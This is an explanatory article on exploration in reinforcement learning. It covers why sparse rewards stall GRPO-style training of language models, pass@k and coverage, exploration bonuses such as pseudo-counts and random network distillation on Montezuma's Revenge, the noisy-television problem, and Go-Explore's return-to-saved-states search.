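# Exploration in game reinforcement learning and the exploration limit in language-model reinforcement learning

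## Why reinforcement learning needs a first success

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and reward. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers developed many of these methods on board games and video games, and later applied reinforcement learning to large language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT in 2022, which learned from human preferences. Much of the work since then has been on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

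In all these settings, the algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that the program tries. Exploration means trying behaviour whose reward is not yet known, in order to find better behaviour. A learner that explores too little fails at some games, and since 2025 researchers have disputed whether language models have the same problem.

In a hypothetical game, a player has four buttons and opens a locked door by making ten presses in one particular order. An episode (one played game) earns 1 point if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. The learner's policy is the rule that sets the probability of pressing each button at each moment. Before training, every button is equally likely, so each episode has a 1 in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) chance of opening the door. A learner that plays 10,000 episodes has about a 1 per cent chance of ever earning the point.

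Policy gradient algorithms, which are common in reinforcement learning, calculate for each episode the adjustment that would make its button presses more likely, then multiply that adjustment by the reward. If the reward is 0, the result is 0. Ten thousand failures therefore leave the policy unchanged, even if one of them had nine presses right, because every failure gets the same reward of 0.

After a first success, learning can be fast. Suppose the updates that follow it raise the probability of each correct press from 0.25 to 0.30. The whole sequence now comes up once in about 169,000 episodes, six times as often as before. At 0.5 per press, it comes up once in 1,024. Almost all the difficulty is in getting the first success. A game whose rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds one is called a hard-exploration game. The best-known example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

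A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and Yang and colleagues apply the terms used for games directly to this process. The state is the problem plus the text so far, a move is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is typically 0 at every token until the last, when it depends on a check of the final answer. The model has far more moves to choose from than a player in a game. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, chooses among some 128,000 tokens at each step, so picking tokens at random would almost never solve an equation.

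Reinforcement learning can work on a language model because the base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning under study begins, already writes sensible attempts, and some of them are right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that game learners often start from nothing, whereas a language model starts with what it learned from text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 per cent at the outset to 77.9 per cent, so the base model could already solve problems of that kind sometimes.

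Success is less likely on harder problems that need long solutions. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of a fully correct solution shrinks exponentially with its length, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a 66-step solution will be fully correct about once in a thousand attempts.

### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The program, called a verifier, gives a fixed reward for a correct answer (1 from here on) and 0 for anything else.

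R1-Zero supplies a real training step in numbers. The algorithm draws 32 questions. For each question the current model writes a group of G = 16 rollouts, that is, complete attempts, which makes 512 in all. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one. Then the algorithm gives every rollout an advantage, a number for how well it did against the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

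Finally, the update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this recipe as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. GRPO avoids the second model by using the group's average reward as the prediction. Its first version used 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a learned reward model instead of a verifier.

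If one rollout in 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +3.87 and each wrong one about −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so unnecessary steps in a correct solution gain probability along with the useful ones.

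Most versions limit how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. The usual limit of 20 per cent lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, but has no effect on how far a token at 0.9 can rise. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, raises the upper limit to 28 per cent so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability in each round.

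If all 16 rollouts fail, forming an all-fail group, every reward is 0, so the mean and each rollout's distance from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, every advantage is then zero, so the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

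Penalizing wrong answers does not solve the problem. *DAPO* gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, but when every answer in a group is wrong, the mean is also −1 and each answer's distance from it is still zero. Two other terms can still change the model, though neither carries information about how to solve the question. R1-Zero was also rewarded for placing its reasoning and its answer between prescribed tags, so the model could learn about format from a group of wrong answers if their formats differed. DeepSeek's formula also includes a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

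If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.001 and G = 16 that is 0.984, so only about 1.6 per cent of groups contain a success. A full step of 32 such questions, or 512 rollouts, has only a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. On easier questions, about 15 per cent of groups contain a success at p = 0.01, and about 81 per cent at p = 0.1. Larger groups help but take more compute. At p = 0.001, 6.2 per cent of groups of 64 contain a success, and an even chance of at least one success takes 693 rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still used groups of 16.

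Some recipes leave such groups out of the update. *DAPO* discards every group in which all rollouts fail or all succeed, since the advantages are zero in both cases, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In tests by Yue and colleagues, this took roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it also doesn't help with the hard questions. When every question gets the same group size, the hard ones mostly produce no signal and drop out, so training settles on questions of middling difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the main difficulty of RLVR as exploring a large space of responses when rewards are sparse.

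When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that question, but training on other questions still updates the same weights. A technique learned on easier problems might raise the probability of solving a hard one from p = 0.001 to p = 0.01, and ordinary training can then raise it further. Much of the dispute is about how far this spillover extends.

### Pass@k, coverage and the question at issue

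Problems that a model solves once in a thousand attempts barely affect its average accuracy. Pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves, is more sensitive to them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem, and 70.2 per cent with 100 attempts. On one problem shown in the paper, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.005. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

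Drawing k attempts once and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the correct attempts c, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. Averaging the result over the problems gives the score. Say a model gets one correct answer in 256 samples. A random selection of 64 misses that answer with probability 192/256, or 0.75, so pass@64 is 0.25. A tempting shortcut is to take 1/256 as the true success rate and compute 1 − (1 − 1/256)^64, which gives 0.22. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, whereas their estimator is not.

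For any one question, pass@16 is also the probability that a group of 16 training rollouts contains at least one success.

A model's coverage is the set of problems it can solve within a stated sampling budget. The definition includes a budget because, as Yue and colleagues remark, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their own budgets go up to 1,024 attempts. Coverage also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

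Training can change a model's results in two ways that average accuracy mixes together. Sharpening raises the probability of correct solutions that the base model already samples now and then. Expansion means coming to solve problems that the base model does not solve within the same sampling budget. An invented example with 100 problems shows how the two look in pass@k:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
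|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 48% |
| 4 | 23% | 60% |
| 16 | 37% | 60% |
| 64 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

In this example, the base model solves 20 problems 50% of the time, another 60 problems 2% of the time, and the last 20 never. The trained model solves 60 problems 80% of the time and the other 40 never. The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each model gets more than about 55 attempts per problem.

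Suppose the 60 problems that the trained model solves are the 20 easy ones, 35 that the base model solved rarely, and 5 that the base model never solved. Then training sharpened performance on the first two sets, expanded coverage by 5 problems, and lost 25 that the base model could solve. The curves show only the net loss of 20. Finding the 5 new problems requires comparing the models problem by problem, so crossing curves alone do not rule out expansion.

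The limit on language-model reinforcement learning could come from a lack of exploration or from the base model's coverage. Better search methods might fix a lack of exploration, as they did in hard-exploration games. If the cause is coverage, reinforcement learning can sharpen what the base model already does but will then run short of successes to reinforce. The cause also affects how much further developers can scale reinforcement learning before its gains become small.

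Yue and colleagues found crossing curves in real models and conclude that the base model bounds what current RLVR can reach. Other researchers report that longer, carefully controlled training does add new solutions. The measure itself is also disputed, because a correct final answer among hundreds of attempts may rest on faulty reasoning. Yang and colleagues survey attempts to give language models the exploration bonus used in games, an extra reward for producing something the learner has rarely or never seen. Cai and colleagues supply the first success from outside by training the model on a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems near the edge of its coverage, then continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models. This is evidence that coverage can grow, but because a teacher was involved, it doesn't show whether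 the models could have found those solutions by exploring on their own.

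## Exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari 2600 game in which the player climbs, jumps and collects objects in rooms full of traps. Each of its three levels is a pyramid of 24 rooms. Learning programs play it through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs 60 Atari games. The software sends the program each new screen and the points scored, and the program responds with one of 18 joystick actions.

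The first points come from a key in the starting room. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb one more ladder (Sasikumar, 2017, *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*). None of these steps earns points. The player must then go back and use the key to open one of two doors to leave the room.

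DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which had reached human-level scores on most of the Atari games by 2015, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. DQN trains a neural network to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, a rule called ε-greedy. Until DQN scores its first points, the estimates don't help it choose actions, and occasional random moves rarely produce the whole sequence needed to score.

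*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a player pressing buttons at random picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. At the usual four frames per step, such a player would pick up the key a hundred or so times in 200 million frames. The paper also reports that several stronger algorithms reliably average about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. A score of 0 therefore reflects a failure to learn from rare successes as well as a failure to explore.

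### Counting screens that never repeat

With an exploration bonus, the learner's reward at each step is the game's points plus β times the bonus, where β is a weight the researcher chooses. A learner that gets down the first ladder and then dies still scores 0 in the game, but it has received bonuses for the unfamiliar screens on the way, so the next update makes the descent more likely.

In a game with few enough states to list, the program can count its visits N to each state and add a bonus of 1/√N to the reward. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The uncertainty of an average over N observations also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks the learner's remaining uncertainty about a state. Theorists have proved limits on how badly a learner with this bonus can do. A bonus that shrinks in proportion to 1/N has no such guarantee, because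 it fades before the learner has explored enough.

Counting how often each exact screen has appeared is useless for exploration in Atari games, because almost no screen appears twice. In Freeway, a chicken crossing a busy road may reach the far side a thousand times, but the cars are in different positions each time, so every arrival counts as the first. Nearly every screen then earns the same bonus, which gives the learner no direction.

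Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that carries over between similar screens. They start from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to any screen on the basis of the screens so far. Call the probability of a particular screen ρ. Now let the model learn from that screen once more, and call its new, usually higher probability ρ′. If the model worked by counting, with N̂ sightings of the screen out of a total of n̂, the two probabilities would be

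ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues require these equations to hold for any density model, and solve them for the two unknowns. Substituting n̂ = N̂/ρ into the equation for ρ′ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

They call N̂ the pseudo-count. It equals the true count when the model's probability for each screen is the screen's observed frequency. For example, a screen that appeared 3 times in 100 has ρ = 0.03 and ρ′ = 4/101, and the formula gives 3.

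The formula becomes useful when the model generalizes. If a new screen closely resembles earlier ones, seeing it once might raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.0011, which gives a pseudo-count of about 10. For a screen unlike any before, the probability might rise from 0.000001 to 0.0001, which gives a pseudo-count of about 0.01. (These probabilities are invented.) The bonus in the Atari experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the result finite when N̂ is zero. The bonus would be about 0.016 for the familiar-looking screen and 0.35 for the unfamiliar one.

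Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey for their density model, CTS, which predicts each pixel from up to four of its neighbours and multiplies the pixel probabilities together. They tested the pseudo-counts on Freeway with a chicken that alternately waited and walked for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with later crossings, despite the changing traffic. It remained far below the true count, which ended at 1,285, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking screens by familiarity than for estimating how often they occurred.

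After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a variant of DQN with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had seen two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Sasikumar's agent, which counted features of the screen instead of whole screens, reached 14 rooms. In the training logs, he saw it find a reward at a dead end and keep returning there for several episodes. Meanwhile, the novelty value of the opposite direction rose until the agent turned around and explored further.

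The results also depended on the learning algorithm used with the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues trained their DQN variant partly on the total points actually earned in each episode. When they removed this part of the training, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the one without it, but its performance quickly deteriorated. A different algorithm, A3C, averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames with the same kind of bonus, but 143 when training treated every lost life as the end of an episode.

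### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wanted a bonus that required little enough computation to use with many copies of a game running in parallel. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks and no density model. Both networks take a screen as input and produce a list of numbers.

The target network has fixed random weights, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given screen. As the agent plays, the predictor network learns to reproduce that output by reducing its squared error on the screens the agent has visited. The remaining error on each screen is the bonus for reaching it. The error is small on familiar kinds of screen, which the predictor has trained on often. It is large on new kinds of screen and shrinks as the agent returns to them.

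In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target network perfectly, and the bonus would then vanish even for screens the agent had never reached. To test for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the training set included more examples of the digit, so ordinary training did not teach the predictor to match the target network on inputs it had barely seen.

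In RND, Burda and colleagues have the underlying algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), predict future points and future bonuses separately, then add the two predictions. This lets them end the points prediction when the game ends but continue the bonus prediction into the next game. If the bonus prediction also ended there, a difficult jump towards an unseen room would put all future bonuses at risk, and the agent would learn to avoid it. If points also carried over, the agent could profit from collecting an easy early reward, dying on purpose and starting again. Points lose 0.1 per cent of their value per step of delay and bonuses lose 1 per cent, so the agent looks further ahead for points.

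Burda and colleagues trained on 1.97 billion frames per game, nearly 20 times as many as the 100 million behind Bellemare and colleagues' average of 3,439. They compared RND with PPO without a bonus, and with a version in which the predictor had to forecast features of the next screen from the current screen and action. These are the average scores at the end of training:

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Next-screen bonus | Average human |
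|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was, to its developers' knowledge, the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the average score rose to 10,070. RND also beat the average human on Venture and Gravitar, but PPO did so on Gravitar without any bonus. On Pitfall!, no version found any positive reward.

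The layout of Montezuma's Revenge suits a novelty bonus particularly well. Keys open doors, and doors lead to rooms the agent has not seen, so an agent searching for new screens collects points along the way. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, and these agents still found more than half of the rooms. Four of five runs in the best setting reached a top score of 6,700. The bonus would help much less in a game where points lie off the path to new screens.

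RND only occasionally stumbled on the solution to the final puzzle of the first level. The last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, any key fits any door, and each key works once. The player must therefore save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, giving up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to offset those points. In their account, RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch or avoid an object, but not long-term plans. Go-Explore, which returns to saved states and explores from there, later scored far higher than RND.

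### How much credit the bonus deserves

Average scores on Montezuma's Revenge more than doubled between the 2016 and 2018 papers, but the learning algorithm had changed as well as the bonus, and training was much longer. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, re-ran several bonuses on the same agent to measure how much each contributed. They used Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and gave every method five runs of 200 million frames. At each frame the game had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence of actions.

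In this first comparison, the 2016 CTS pseudo-count reached 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, while the other exploration methods consistently reached 2,500 and often went further. The fuller version of the study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), reports averages close to 5,000 for RND, CTS and a pseudo-count that uses the neural network PixelCNN as its density model. Rainbow with plain ε-greedy did poorly, and every bonus had a large lead over it except the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the consequences of the agent's own actions.

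The bonuses' advantage over ε-greedy largely disappeared on the other six games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards. Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the two on these games, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy won by a significant margin. The games had been classed as hard because DQN with ε-greedy could not find a high-scoring policy. Rainbow with the same ε-greedy rule matched the bonus methods, so how hard a game is to explore evidently depends on the learner as well as the game. The bonus methods still scored well below human level on five of the six games in the 2019 comparison.

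On easy games, a bonus can lower the agent's score by drawing it away from points it could simply collect. On a standard set of five mostly easy games, CTS did worse than ε-greedy on all but one, while RND and ICM matched ε-greedy but never beat it. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised a few scores and lowered others by roughly the same amount. Bonuses that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on other games.

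Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. First, researchers usually tune settings such as β on Montezuma's Revenge, which might make an agent explore too much in other games. When they retuned CTS and RND on five other games, scores rose on those five but hardly at all on easy games outside the set. Second, the bonuses might have needed more training, but extending it from 200 million to 1 billion frames did not help any method on the hard games.

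From this they conclude that the recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in the agent's architecture than from better exploration. That seems right for the progress from one bonus to the next, since the 2016 bonus did as well as the 2018 bonus when both ran on the same agent. But it does not explain the difference between having a bonus and having none, because Rainbow still needed a bonus to do well on this game when the architecture was fixed.

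The comparison is also not quite fair to RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that they used only its bonus formula and left out the accompanying techniques, which Burda and colleagues had found critical to the final score. A test by Burda and colleagues suggests the opposite conclusion. They changed only what the predictor had to predict, and the average score on Montezuma's Revenge was 8,152 with one target and 400 with the other. PPO alone scored 2,497, so a badly chosen bonus can be worse than none within the same agent.

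### Earning a bonus without learning anything

The agent that scored 400 spent its time walking back and forth between two rooms. Its bonus was the error in predicting the next screen. Because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, it was impossible to predict whether an agent at the edge of a room would cross into the next one. The error there never shrank, so the agent kept receiving the bonus.

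Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent with such a bonus comes across a television showing static. Every frame of static is unpredictable, so the agent earns the largest bonus by watching it forever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the failure as a confusion of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink. A useful bonus would reward only the reduction of epistemic uncertainty, but prediction error includes both kinds.

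RND avoids one source of the problem because its predictor only has to match a fixed function of the current screen, which has a definite answer, rather than guess what comes next. But if the screen contains static, each moment of static is a new input. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested RND in a small world where half the area displayed random pixels. When RND received those pixels as input, it drew the agent to the noise, as a plain prediction-error bonus did. When RND received only the agent's state, it avoided this trap, but late in training the agent still spent just under half its time in the random half, where there was nothing to learn.

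The harm done by noise varies. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested agents in a four-room maze with one noisy room. An agent with PPO and RND spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal. But the noise cut its success rate by only slightly more, about 11 per cent compared with 8 per cent. *CIG* (2026) also tests agents with noise, using small worlds in which the floor takes on new random colours each time the agent uses its "drop" action, so the agent can trigger the noise itself.

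Ordinary games can have the same effect without added noise. When Sasikumar set β too high on Freeway, the chicken stood still and collected novelty rewards from the changing traffic. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.035 made novelty worth less relative to points and brought the agent's performance back to about the baseline. This fix works only if the agent can find the points.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that the problem extends beyond prediction errors. They imagine a machine with a display and an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, the display keeps responding to button presses with digits and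 random colours, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. In either case, it hears the alarm if it rings, and it knows from the start how the display works.

Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing, because an agent that inspects could still reproduce everything the display would have shown by choosing the digits itself and tossing a coin for the colours. Playing would not give the agent the answer it would have got from inspecting, since the alarm might still ring after any period of silence.

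Several well-known bonuses nevertheless favour playing. With a pseudo-count bonus of the kind Bellemare and colleagues introduced, every policy that maximizes the total over 64 or more steps skips the inspection, because varied observations earn more than repeated ones. The playing agent keeps seeing all four possible observations, while the inspecting agent sees almost only zeros. In a simplified version, where an observation with N earlier sightings earns 1/√(N + 1), 400 identical observations earn about 39 in all, while 400 spread evenly over four kinds earn about 74.

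A reward for surprise leads the agent to the same preference. The reward is larger when the agent's forecast gave the observation a lower probability, so every toss of a fair coin yields one bit, even though the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin. Empowerment, a reward for influence over future observations, encourages the agent to play because the buttons change the digits.

A reward for information gain, meaning the change in the agent's beliefs about which machine it faces, favours inspection for any finite number of steps. Viteri and colleagues also prove more generally that a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some initial probability. But two other measures of belief change give a higher total score for learning three facts one at a time than for learning the same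 three and a fourth all at once, because several small changes can add up to more than one large one.

These results concern policies that maximize each reward exactly, in environments built to expose the differences. They do not predict how an agent would behave during training. An agent that ends up playing with the display may have tried the inspection many times earlier, in which case its training history would contain the answer even though its final policy does not use it.

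## Go-Explore and the value of returning to saved states

An agent with an exploration bonus has to find its own way back to each promising place, using a policy that changes throughout training. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argue that two problems hold such agents back. The agent can lose track of a promising place, which they call detachment, or fail to get back there before exploring further, which they call derailment. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, records the places it has reached and returns to them directly.

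The Go-Explore paper illustrates detachment with an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. The agent explores half of the western maze, collecting bonuses for novelty, until a few random actions take it into the eastern one. It then follows new bonuses through all of that maze. By then, training on the eastern maze has overwritten much of what its neural network had learned about the western one. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers a bonus, but the path to it does not, because the agent has already collected the bonuses there. Letting old bonuses grow back would not solve this, because the agent could keep abandoning one maze for the other.

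Derailment comes from the random actions most agents take to explore. Suppose a promising room lies at the end of a 100-step route on which any wrong step is fatal. An agent knows the route, but one time in ten it picks at random among ten actions, so each step has a 9% chance of being wrong. It reaches the room about once in 12,500 episodes. With less randomness, it would reach the room more often but explore less once there.

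### What saved progress is worth

In a game of ten steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right, a player who guesses from the start each time succeeds with probability 1 in 10¹⁰, so a success takes 10 billion tries on average. If the player can save the game after each right step and restart from there, each step takes ten guesses on average, and the whole game takes about 100. Saving makes the difficulties of the steps add up instead of multiply, so a twenty-step game takes about 200 guesses instead of 10²⁰.

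Loading a saved game is convenient but not essential to this result. A player who replayed the known steps without mistakes before each guess would make about 550 moves in all. But the player does need some sign that a step was right. If the screen looked the same after right and wrong guesses, the player would not know which positions to save.

### How Go-Explore finds a route

Go-Explore first searches for a high-scoring route through the game, then trains a neural network to play. The search keeps an archive of places, which starts with only the opening position. It repeatedly chooses a place from the archive, returns to it, explores from it and updates the archive.

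Storing every distinct screen would fill the archive with near-duplicates. The 2019 version therefore converts each screen to grey, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and keeps only eight shades. The algorithm then treats all screens that look identical as one place, called a cell. For each cell, the archive holds the sequence of actions that led there, the saved state of the emulator (the software that runs the game), the score so far and the length of the route.

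The choice of cell favours those the search has seldom visited. In a later version of the algorithm, published in *Nature*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, give each cell the weight

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration steps that have passed through the cell. A cell with C = 3 has a weight of 0.5 and one with C = 99 has a weight of 0.1, so Go-Explore is five times as likely to start from the first. This is almost the formula for a count-based exploration bonus. Here, though, it decides where the next search begins, and the agent doesn't have to learn how to get there.

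To return to a cell, Go-Explore loads the saved emulator state. It then takes 100 random actions, each with a 95 per cent chance of repeating the one before, so it holds each button for about 20 actions on average. In Montezuma's Revenge, it stops early if the character dies. It adds any new cell it passes through to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, it replaces the old route and saved state with the new ones.

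### Turning a route into a player

The search produces a fixed list of button presses, which works only if the game responds exactly as it did before. Standard tests prevent such exact repetition by starting the game with a random number of forced pauses, up to 30, and then repeating some actions at random, as in the tests by Ali Taïga and colleagues.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore use the route as a demonstration to train a neural network with the randomness switched on. They adapted the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen introduced in 2018 to learn Montezuma's Revenge from one human demonstration. The algorithm starts the agent near the end of the route and trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning until it scores at least as well from there as the demonstration did. It then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats this until the agent starts from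 the opening screen. At each stage the agent only has to learn a short new stretch, because it has already mastered the rest of the route.

Training on a single route that completed the first level worked in only 40 per cent of attempts. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave the agent ten routes from separate searches, all five attempts succeeded. The agent has to match a route's score but not its moves, so it can drop detours and outscore the routes it learned from.

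### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Both papers report results with and without game-specific knowledge. With that knowledge, a cell records the character's position, room, level and keys instead of a shrunken image of the screen. The search scores below come from a deterministic game, in which the same actions always have the same effect. The tested scores come from the final neural network playing with randomness turned on.

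| Version | Game-specific knowledge | Average search score | Average tested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No | 57,439 | 43,763 |
| 2019 | Yes | 148,220 | 666,474 |
| 2021 | No | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| 2021 | Yes | Finished level 3 | 1,731,645 |

The average human score is 4,753, and the best earlier average under the same test conditions was 11,618. Even without game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore scored almost four times the previous best. It also used far more experience. The 2021 result without such knowledge took 30 billion frames across ten searches and the training that followed, while RND took 1.97 billion.

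The human world record is 1,219,200 points. In 2019, only individual games beat it. The best scored 18,003,200 points over 28.7 hours of play, without the usual limit of 400,000 frames (just under two hours). The 2021 average of 1,731,645 points beat the record within that limit.

The search explored less of the game than these scores suggest. Every level after the third is nearly identical to it. In 2019 the demonstrations stopped at the end of level 3, with scores between 35,200 and 51,900, while the trained agents completed 49.7 levels on average. The search only had to find a way through three levels, and most of the agents' points came from reliably completing near-copies of the third.

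### Returning without a saved game

Go-Explore can load a saved state, which ordinary agents cannot do. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) cites theoretical results in which access to a resettable simulator allows efficient learning where standard reinforcement learning is provably inefficient. Go-Explore and RND scores therefore measure performance on different problems.

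Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most robot learning already takes place in simulators, because training on a real robot is slow and can damage it. If a simulator can save its state, they see no reason not to use that ability. In Montezuma's Revenge, the search could also have returned to earlier states by replaying its stored actions from the start. The runs that completed the first level without game-specific knowledge took 640 million frames on average, and would have taken about 33 billion with replay. This increase of about 50 times is large, but far smaller than the gap between 100 guesses and 10 billion.

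The 2021 paper also trains a neural network to return to saved cells while the game behaves randomly. The network receives the current screen and a goal cell. It did badly in early trials when the goal was the distant destination, so it instead follows the stored route one cell at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for each cell along the way and 3 for the last. If it takes longer to reach the next cell than the stored route did, the algorithm gradually makes its actions more random. This adds exploration only where the agent is stuck, which reduces derailment.

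After arriving, the agent either acts at random or aims for more cells, including some it has never reached. It discovered about four times as many new cells by aiming for cells as by acting at random, because the network could reuse skills such as getting past a familiar obstacle. This version needs no second training phase. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames, and its score was still rising.

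Go-Explore can work without restoring states, though its score was then far below 1,731,645. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version only with game-specific cells, so it is unclear how well it would do with neither saved states nor game-specific knowledge.

### Lucky routes

A search in a deterministic game can also find routes that succeed only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway. There is a safe bridge some distance away, but if the traffic repeats exactly on every attempt, the search will eventually find a series of lucky steps straight across the road. This route is shorter, so it replaces the one over the bridge in the archive. No amount of later training can make it reliable, because real traffic is different every time.

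The Go-Explore paper defends training without randomness mainly by arguing that many tasks only need the final result to be reliable. For tasks that need randomness throughout training, it proposes a version in which the agent learns to return to saved states instead of having them restored. For example, if a bridge is the only reliable way across a road, an agent that must cross again on every visit will rarely reach the far side by any other route, so unreliable routes tend not to enter the archive. The paper also suggests keeping a wider choice of routes for the second phase.

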